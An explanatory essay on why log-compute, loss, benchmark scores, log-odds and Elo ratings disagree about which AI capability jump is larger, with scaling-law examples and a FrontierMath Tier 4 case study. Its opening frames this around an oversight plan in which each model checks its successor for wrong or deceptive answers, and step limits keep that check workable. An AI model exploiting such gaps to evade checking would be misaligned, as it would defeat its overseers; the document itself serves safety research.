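# Why log-compute, Elo and benchmark scores rank the same AI capability jump differently

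## Ranking models and ranking the steps between them

A *capability step* is the difference in ability between an AI model and its successor. People can measure it, for example, by the amount of computing used in training, the share of test questions answered correctly, or a rating based on wins and losses against other models. These measures usually give the same answer about which of two models is better, but often give different answers about which of two steps was larger.

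The disagreement matters to one plan for keeping advanced AI safe. People may be unable to check the work of a system far more capable than they are, so under this plan each generation of AI helps align the next, meaning it helps make its successor reliably do what its developers intend. The current model, which people have already tested and have some reason to trust, reads the new model's outputs, writes tests for it and flags answers that look wrong or deceptive. This can work only while the current model can still follow what the new one is doing. If the gap is too wide, it may be unable to tell a bad answer from a good one. A *step limit* is meant to prevent this by capping the size of a capability step, or by requiring new checks once a step exceeds a stated size. Smaller steps mean more handovers, though, and a flaw can slip through at each. Any step limit also has to be stated as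 a number in some unit.

### The units

*Log-compute* measures the computation that goes into training a model. If training takes C arithmetic operations, log-compute is log₁₀ C, so every tenfold increase, such as from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, adds one unit. Training methods also improve, so *effective compute* measures how much compute older methods would have needed for the same result. Neither figure measures ability directly. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on whether anyone can measure the size of AI advances, Lewis (2026) points out that ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.

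*Loss* measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln p, and loss is the mean of these errors. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%. Loss falls as compute grows, but the curve flattens.

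A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right, so 60 correct answers out of 200 make 30%. Scores have a *floor* and a *ceiling*, and real differences between models hardly change the score near either one. The floor can be above zero, since guessing on questions with five options earns 20% on average. The ceiling can be below 100% if some of the answer keys are wrong.

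The *log-odds* of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. The conversion stretches differences near 0% and 100% relative to those near 50%.

An *Elo rating* comes from contests. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the system for chess, and it now serves for AI models too, with people or automatic graders judging which of two models did better. For players with ratings A and B, the usual formula is

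P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

The odds in A's favour are therefore 10^((A − B)/400), so a gap of 400 points means 10 to 1, or about 91%. Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that P is strictly an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. The 400 is a historical accident. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, so doubling that number in the formula made one class worth roughly a 75% score. The formula gives 76% for a 200-point gap. Ratings also depend on the *rating pool*, the set of rivals, tasks and judges whose results go into them.

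A *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times, fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t))).

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Lewis gives a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

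The Elo formula and the time-horizon formula are nearly the same equation. Both use an S-shaped curve, called the *link function*, to convert a gap into an expected score. In Elo the gap is between a model and a rival, and in time horizon it is between a model and a task. Some single-number indices of AI ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, also use a link function. The choice of link function strongly affects which steps between models come out large.

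### What a scale has to preserve

People were debating what conclusions numbers like these can support before AI existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, and after years of debate its members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement", and that there are several kinds. He distinguished them by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as it was before.

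On an *ordinal* scale only the order carries information. The hardness of minerals is his example. Any transformation that keeps the order is harmless, so one could square all the (positive) numbers and lose nothing. On an *interval* scale equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, and the only harmless changes have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit this way. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the step from 30 to 50 on either thermometer, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, so the only harmless change is multiplication by a positive constant, as from inches to feet, and "twice as much" makes sense. (He also listed *nominal* scales, which are mere labels, like the numbers on football shirts.)

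An ordinal scale is enough to rank models, but not to rank the steps between them. The standard way to compare any two steps is with an interval scale.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe where an interval scale could come from. They summarise work that they and two colleagues, David Krantz and Amos Tversky, published in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Suppose observers can compare gaps directly: they can judge that x exceeds y by at least as much as u exceeds v. Measurement then means finding a number φ for each object such that this judgement holds exactly when

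φ(x) − φ(y) ≥ φ(u) − φ(v).

Such numbers exist only if the judgements are consistent in certain ways. One key condition is that gaps must add up. If the gap from x to y is at least as large as the gap from x′ to y′, and the gap from y to z is at least as large as the gap from y′ to z′, then the gap from x to z must be at least as large as the gap from x′ to z′.

For AI models, people usually reverse this procedure. They start with the numbers, subtract, and read off which step was larger, rather than starting with consistent judgements about which steps are larger and finding numbers to fit them. Lewis allows that people can roughly order some gaps without a scale. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. But such rough judgements settle only the easy cases.

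Several AI units measure something on a well-defined scale. Minutes and arithmetic operations have true zeros, so they are on ratio scales. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, cites Stevens and classes his ratings as an interval scale, on which the numbers are arbitrary and only differences have a meaning in terms of probabilities. The difficulty is in going from the measured quantity to ability in general. To borrow an example from Lewis, a sprint time measures a footballer's speed on a ratio scale, but nobody thinks that footballing ability rises in proportion to speed. Similarly, a model that beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1000 to 1, but that does not make it a thousand times better at coding.

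### How a curve reverses two steps

If two units measure the same thing and the second is a strictly increasing function g of the first, then a model that scores higher than another in the first unit also scores higher in the second. Both units therefore rank the models in the same order, whatever the shape of g.

A change of units that keeps models in order can still reorder the steps between them. A step from a to b has size b − a in the first unit and g(b) − g(a) in the second, which is b − a multiplied by the average slope of g between the two points. If g is steep in one region and shallow in another, a short step in the steep region can become larger than a long step in the shallow one. Only a straight line, the x′ = ax + b that Stevens allows for interval scales, has the same slope everywhere and so is sure to keep every pair of steps in order.

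If one model raises a benchmark score from 10% to 30% and a later model raises it from 90% to 99%, the steps are 20 and 9 percentage points. In log-odds, the first step goes from −2.20 to −0.85, a gain of 1.35, and the second goes from 2.20 to 4.60, a gain of 2.40. The second step is now the larger one because the log-odds curve has an average slope of about 26.6 over that step and 6.75 over the first. This roughly fourfold difference in slope more than offsets the second step being less than half as long in percentage points.

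Other ways of stating the same four scores fall on one side or the other.

| Unit | 10% to 30% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 | 9 |
| Successes multiplied by | 3 | 1.1 |
| Failures divided by | 1.3 | 10 |
| Log-odds gained | 1.35 | 2.40 |
| Elo points gained, if each question counts as a game | 235 | 417 |

All of these are legitimate measures. Counting successes shows a tripling followed by almost no change, while counting failures shows a modest improvement followed by a tenfold one. Which unit is better depends on what the tasks are for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where everything short of near-perfect reliability may be equally useless, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and a higher rate is a bonus. The move from 90% to 99% therefore matters most for the autopilot, and the move away from zero matters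 most for breakthroughs.

Units without a ceiling have the same problem. An increase in time horizon from 1 hour to 2 hours is smaller than an increase from 10 hours to 15 when measured in hours, but larger when measured in doublings. Similarly, increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations adds ten times as many operations as increasing it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, but the two steps are equal in log-compute.

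Two rating scales can rank steps differently even when their curves look alike. Elo's original system used the normal distribution, or bell curve, while the modern formula uses the logistic curve. The two give similar predictions over most of their range. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 92% in Elo's system and 91% under the logistic formula. In Elo's printed table, raising an expected score from 50% to 75% against a given opponent takes about 193 points, and raising it from 90% to 97% takes about 172. Under the logistic formula, the same steps take 191 and 222 points, so changing only the curve reverses which step is larger. The logistic curve has fatter tails, meaning it predicts more upsets, so a 97% score implies a bigger rating advantage. Chess has enough games to check which curve fits the upsets better. As Lewis observes, results in the tails are much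 noisier for AI benchmarks, and the data there may not settle the question.

Is there a fact about which step is really larger? The physicist Ernst Mach raised the equivalent question about heat in 1896, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Thermometer liquids expand at different rates that are not linearly related, so two temperature rises that are equal by one liquid can be unequal by another. Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands uniformly until people choose a standard. Realists about measurement disagree, holding that a quantity like temperature exists independently of the instruments and that this is why better instruments tend to converge.

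AI measurement is in a worse position than early thermometry on either view. Lewis points out that the scales of different thermometer liquids differed only by small distortions, whereas measures of AI progress differ in their basic shape, with some rising in a straight line over time and others exponentially. Physicists could also calibrate against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI has few such anchors. A step limit may not require an answer to the philosophical question, though. The limit is meant to keep the old model able to check the new one, so it needs a unit in which equal steps mean equal losses of that ability, wherever they start. Experiments would have to determine whether any of the units above comes close.

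### Curvature and different abilities

Rescaling a score along a rising curve can reverse which of two steps is larger only if one step both starts and ends higher than the other. Suppose a model that scores 40% has two possible successors, one at 55% and one at 60%. The step to 60% includes the whole step to 55% plus an extra stretch, and that stretch has a positive size on any rising curve, so the step to 60% is always larger. In the same way, any step that lies inside another is smaller in every unit that is a rising function of the score, as 40% to 60% is smaller than 30% to 70%. Steps that only partly overlap can still reverse, because the shared stretch adds the same amount to both and cancels.

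A developer comparing several candidate successors to one current model can rank the steps to them in percentage points or in log-odds and get the same order. For that starting point, a limit in one unit translates exactly into a limit in the other. This equivalence fails when a rule applies the same limit to successive models, because their starting points differ. A cap of 2 units of log-odds allows the step from 10% to 30% and forbids the one from 90% to 99%. A cap of 15 percentage points forbids the first step and allows the second. Once a model has passed 85%, the 15-point cap can't forbid any further gain on that benchmark, because fewer than 15 points remain.

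Two steps from the *same* model can still change places, but only if the units measure partly different abilities. Suppose a model scores 60% on a mathematics benchmark and has an Elo rating of 1300 from human judges of its conversation. One successor, after heavy training on mathematics, reaches 80% and 1320. Another, with more work on its writing, reaches 65% and 1400. The first step is larger on the benchmark (20 points against 5), but the second is larger in Elo (100 points against 20). No increasing curve can convert these benchmark scores into the Elo ratings, because the successors themselves rank differently in the two units, with the one that is better at mathematics rated lower for conversation.

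In general, if two steps start from the same model and a change of units reverses their ranking, it must also reverse the ranking of the two successor models. So a change in the ranking of *models*, if it is too large to be chance, is evidence that the units measure different things. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that they measure the same thing. If two units put a handful of models in the same order, some rising curve will always connect the two sets of numbers, so we cannot tell from those models alone whether a reversed pair of steps came from curvature or from a difference in what the units measure. Testing another model with a different mix of strengths might help distinguish the two.

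The same gain in benchmark score can reflect different gains in capability. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more problems on a mathematics benchmark. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that all 60 problems happened to need. Vaintrob argues that even the ranking of models is less reliable than it looks, because a model that scores 30% could be better at mathematics than one that scores 50% and merely lack some incidental skill that the other has. Averaging over many benchmarks helps less than one would hope. She suggests that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth something like three independent observations, since the people who build benchmarks tend to select for similar things.

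The mix of tests in an index can also change over time. Lewis gives the example of an index whose makers add a batch of hard coding tests. A model that is especially strong at coding will then jump ahead of the earlier trend, at least partly because the index now gives more weight to coding. Two steps measured a year apart on such an index may differ in size because the models changed, because the link function is steeper in one region than in another, or because the later step partly measured a different mix of abilities.

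## From compute to loss to accuracy in one family of models

Developers often train several language models that share a design, a data mixture and a training method, and differ only in scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training text. In such a family, a model's training compute roughly determines its loss, and its loss roughly determines its accuracy on a benchmark. The models also have much the same mix of strengths, so if the larger of two steps in one unit is the smaller in another, the likely cause is the shape of the curves that connect the units.

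### Loss against compute

Researchers usually describe the loss of a family with a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a).

C is training compute, A and a are positive constants, and E is a floor that loss approaches but never reaches. The floor exists because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, which is a straight line with slope −a. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a is small for many language models, so a many-fold increase in compute may reduce loss only modestly. The slope can also change from one range of scale to another, so a law fitted to one range may not hold in another.

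The exponent a depends on how quickly a family's loss falls as parameters and training text increase. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a common formula is L = E + K/N^α + B/D^β, and training takes about 6ND operations. With a fixed budget, more parameters mean less text. Loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would lower it equally, which happens when α·K/N^α = β·B/D^β. The terms K/N^α and B/D^β then shrink in proportion as the budget grows, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the exponent for compute as a = αβ/(α + β).

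*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimated these constants from models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. It found α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, which gives *a* ≈ 0.17. It estimated the floor at 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6.

That is a wide interval for a number that strongly affects extrapolation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models from the public Pythia family and used them to predict the loss of larger ones on a set of test passages. A power law with no floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%.

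### Accuracy against loss

The second curve is S-shaped. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a function equivalent to

accuracy = b + m / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, b + m is the curve's upper limit, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. A weak model has high loss and guesses. As loss falls, accuracy rises, then levels off as fewer wrong answers remain to correct.

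The curve has this shape partly because benchmarks give no credit for partial success. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* makes the same point about long chains of reasoning, where reliability per step can improve smoothly while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

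### Steps P and Q

The following family is illustrative and describes no real models. Its benchmark consists of questions with four options, so guessing earns 25%.

L = 1.7 + 0.8·(C/10²²)^(−0.15)

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 2.25)))

At 10²² operations the bracket in the first formula equals 1, so loss is 1.7 + 0.8 = 2.5. The exponent in the second formula is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, and e^2.5 is about 12.18, so accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75/13.18, or 30.69%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

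| Training compute | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.296 | 25.00% |
| 10²² | 2.500 | 30.69% |
| 10²³ | 2.266 | 59.44% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.101 | 86.21% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.901 | 97.78% |

Step P is the move from 10²² to 10²³ operations, and step Q is the move from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. The next table also includes the earlier move from 10²⁰ to 10²².

| Unit | 10²⁰ to 10²² | P: 10²² to 10²³ | Q: 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
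|---|---|---|---|
| Log-compute gained | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fall in loss | 0.796 | 0.234 | 0.200 |
| Percentage points gained | 5.7 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Log-odds gained | 0.28 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Log-odds gained, after correcting for guessing | 7.96 | 2.34 | 2.00 |

Q is twice as large as P in log-compute. P is slightly larger than Q in loss and about two and a half times as large as Q in percentage points.

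The loss curve explains the first reversal. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor. P starts 0.8 above the floor, so its tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.234. Q starts only 0.401 above the floor, so its first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.117 and its second by 0.083.

The S-curve then widens P's lead. It is steepest at a loss of 2.25, which this family reaches at about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just after P ends. Over P, each 0.1 of loss is worth 12.3 points of accuracy on average. Over Q it is worth 5.8, because the benchmark is close to its ceiling. (Real benchmarks saturate in much the same way.)

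The earliest step, a hundredfold increase in compute, shows the largest mismatch between loss and accuracy. It lowers loss by nearly 0.80, more than P and Q combined, but adds only 5.7 points to the benchmark score because the models are still mostly guessing.

The two log-odds rows also rank P and Q differently. In ordinary log-odds, Q is larger than P. One way to correct for guessing is to rescale accuracy so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 1. The log-odds of the rescaled score are exactly −10(L − 2.25), so every gain is ten times the fall in loss, and P is again larger. A rule stated in log-odds would therefore need to specify whether to correct for guessing.

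The ranking of P and Q by loss depends only on the exponent, a. If x = 10^(−a), P lowers loss by 0.8(1 − x) and Q lowers it by 0.8x²(1 − x²). The 0.8 cancels and the floor appears in neither expression, so P is larger whenever a is above about 0.122. The exponent of 0.15 in the example and the 0.17 from Qin and colleagues' estimates are both above that, but not by much. In a family with an exponent of 0.12, Q would be the larger step in loss too.

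Taking the logarithm of the loss above the floor also makes loss agree with log-compute. In that unit, Q is exactly twice P if the floor really is 1.7. With the same losses and an assumed floor of 1.5, Q would be only about 1.5 times P. Real estimates of the floor are uncertain, so a step limit in this unit would depend partly on a guess.

### How well real models follow the curves

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two-curve method on models that differed only in scale. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training the small models took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations in total, less than 1% of what the two large ones needed. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 points of their actual accuracy. Across all eight, the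 average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion model and 4.2 for the 13-billion model. They measured loss on the benchmarks' correct answers, not on general text.

Other researchers skip loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks. They first rescaled multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. Calling the result Q′, they fitted

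−ln Q′ = A/C^α,

which also gives an S-shape when plotted against log-compute. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 points, although it reached 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

On the same data, predictions that went through loss had errors roughly three times as large as those of direct predictions. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding, in which a small error in predicted loss becomes a larger error in accuracy. In the illustrative family, an error of 0.01 in loss near the middle of the S-curve changes the predicted accuracy by almost 2 points. But the direct method has trouble when accuracy is near chance, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above it.

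The choice between these two S-shapes changes how much Q adds, but not the ranking of P and Q. If the direct formula is fitted to the accuracies at the two ends of P and then extended, Q adds 14.1 points instead of the 11.6 in the original example, which is still less than half of what P adds.

Predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted model grows. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia models spanning about five orders of magnitude of compute, using problems where the model has to write out a solution. Predictions for the model trained with the most compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of it. Step Q spans two orders of magnitude, so on this evidence a forecaster with models only up to 10²⁴ could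 just barely predict where it ends.

Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the number of attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They fitted a power law with a floor to the negative logarithm of the success rate. With one attempt per problem, a tenfold increase in compute reduced the part above the floor by about 24%. With 10,000 attempts, it reduced that part by about 58%, and the floor disappeared. So even for the same models and problems, the measured gain from a given increase in compute depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

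Small models' scores near the bottom of a benchmark give almost no information about their progress. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that gives models hints of varying strength and measures how their accuracy rises. Accuracy rose smoothly with hint strength, even for models that scored almost zero without hints. The curve that used hints predicted the largest model's unaided score with a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for a standard curve. Progress like that between 10²⁰ and 10²² in the example may therefore be measurable on the benchmark's own questions, even though the ordinary score hides it.

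Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, also produces S-curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study them. Their formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, R_max is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

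The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods did better than others with little compute but worse with more, so their curves crossed.

Extrapolating to twice the compute is a fairly easy test, though. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this S-curve with a straight line in log-compute. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, and both extrapolated reliably to twice the compute in mathematics, with more variation in coding and planning. At higher compute, however, the S-curve's gains shrink towards zero, while the straight line still adds the same amount for every tenfold increase. Runs from the middle of the range may not show which formula is right, and so may not show which of two later steps would be larger.

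### Models with equal loss and unequal accuracy

A developer's successive models rarely differ only in scale. If the data or the training method also changes, two models with the same loss can have different accuracies.

The clearest case comes from *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data but with different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. One used AdamW, a standard optimizer. The other added the paper's method, Nexus, which favours solutions that suit many kinds of training text at once over those that only do well on average. The losses were nearly equal, at 1.606 and 1.602, but the AdamW model scored 44% on GSM8K and the Nexus model 59%.

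But the Nexus model did 3.2 points worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its average gain over eight benchmarks was only 3.2 points. A pair of smaller models showed an average gain of 1.7 points. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore be luck or specific to GSM8K. Still, in the illustrative family, a difference of 0.004 in loss changes accuracy by at most 0.75 points anywhere on the S-curve.

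Chen and colleagues also tried a third optimizer, Muon, which lowered loss by 0.029 relative to AdamW and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. Nexus lowered loss by only 0.004 but raised accuracy by 3.2 points, so Muon is the larger improvement in loss and Nexus the larger in accuracy. Both gains are measured from the same AdamW model, so if the 0.9-point gap in accuracy is real, the reversal comes from a difference in what loss and accuracy measure, not from curvature.

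Smaller changes can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models within five groups. The models in each group had the same family, size and ratio of text to parameters, and differed only in weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in three of the groups some did worse.

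Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that others had trained on different collections of web text. On a benchmark of conversational questions, one collection seemed to give better accuracy for a given loss when they measured loss on web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on code. As loss fell, accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks they examined. On the rest, it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse at some point.

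Krajewski and colleagues explain their small errors by arguing that accuracy becomes predictable once a family has passed a certain scale on a given task, provided the data mixture stays fixed. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report consistent evidence in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They fitted S-curves from loss to accuracy on 66 tasks, using each model's true loss so that all of the error came from predicting accuracy from loss. The average error was 3.56 points, and errors were about four times as large on new model families as on repeats of familiar training runs with a different random seed. A neural network that was also given the loss on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores reduced the average error to 1.99 points. Averaging the loss seems to discard useful information, since two models can have the same mean loss but do badly on different tokens.

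Loss on general text is an even weaker guide for comparing models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean identical orders. They then had each model read worked solutions by expert systems and recorded measures such as how often its top guess for the next token matched the expert's. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose it. Similar measures roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute during training. These proxies may be a better basis than loss for comparing steps, but they require expert solutions to the right kind of task.

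Compute has a related problem, because better methods get more from the same number of operations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports on more than 500 models that used between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations. Choosing training documents that resembled the benchmarks had the same effect as using 2.1 times the compute with a strong existing selection method, or 4.7 times the compute with unfiltered data. A factor of 4.7 is 0.67 units of log-compute, or two thirds of step P, although the number of operations does not change.

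Effective compute is meant to count such gains, but the right multiplier can depend on scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a training method equivalent to 1.6 times the compute at 10²⁰ operations. Its fitted curves imply a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵. Using one multiplier at every scale would therefore misstate the size of some steps.

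Methods also improve over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of publicly available models and fitted an S-curve in log-compute to roughly the top 2% at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept shifting upward over time, so later models reached higher accuracy with the same compute. An increase in mathematics scores between two models released at different dates therefore combines the effects of scale and better methods.

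Suppose the illustrative family adopts a better optimizer during Q, and the change raises its score by 15 points at equal loss, as on GSM8K. The model at 10²⁴, still using the old method, would score 71.2% instead of the curve's 86.2%. Q would then add about 27 points, nearly as many as P's 28.8. If the change instead lowered loss by 0.029, as Muon did, Q would lower loss by 0.229 in total, against 0.234 for P. In either case, one ordinary training improvement would almost erase P's lead. Q would still be exactly twice P in log-compute, which measures the number of operations and not how well the developer used them.

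## A benchmark from first scores to saturation: FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In 14 months, the best models went from solving almost none of them to almost all of them, so its scores cover both the low and high ends of the scale.

Most of the problems come from professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one question that a computer can grade, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). The original set had 50 problems. Two are public samples, and models are scored on the other 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer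 earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. The answer is often an integer or an algebraic expression, so blind guessing earns almost nothing.

### The record scores

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI. Manifold's forecasting page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which opened on launch day, gives 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or 3 of 48 problems. Wolf (2025) reported that week in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most other leading models scored zero.

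GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in October, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The revised set has 43 problems, 41 of them scored (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Claude Fable 5 led it at first with 88% (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved.

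| When | Model | Solved | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | −2.71 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 18.8% | −1.47 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31.3% | −0.79 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 87.8% | 1.97 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 3.69 |

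LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a third-party listing, also shows GPT-5.5 Pro at 39.6% in April 2026, which would be 19 of 48 problems. The listing does not record who ran the test.

Epoch AI did not test all the models under the same conditions. In November 2025 it raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with the usual setup. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's answers counted as wrong only because the connection to the model kept failing, so its score could have been as high as 12 of 48.

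OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's record scores, because GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of those 28 problems but 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

### The steps in points and in log-odds

| Step | Points gained | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5 Pro | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3 | 0.48 |
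| Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 12.5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.3 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5 (test revised) | 50.3 | 2.48 |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra | 9.8 | 1.71 |

Two pairs of steps change order when measured in log-odds instead of points. The step from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro is twice as large in points as the step from o4-mini to GPT-5 Pro, but slightly smaller in log-odds. It is also larger in points than the step from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, but much smaller in log-odds. Three of the steps are the same size in points, at three problems each, but range from 0.28 to 0.76 in log-odds.

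The first reversal still holds after a later correction. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem, bringing its score to 7 of 48. The step from o4-mini to GPT-5 Pro therefore grows to 8.3 points and 0.94 in log-odds. It is still the smaller step in points, and is now more clearly the larger one in log-odds.

The step from March to June 2026 is the largest in both units, but the test changed between those dates. GPT-5 Pro scored 12.5% on the original version and 19.5% on the revision, a difference of 0.53 in log-odds. Subtracting that from the step's 2.48 leaves 1.95, still more than any other step. The adjustment is rough because it rests on one model. Repairing a hard problem helps only models that can solve it, so stronger models may have gained more from the revision than GPT-5 Pro did.

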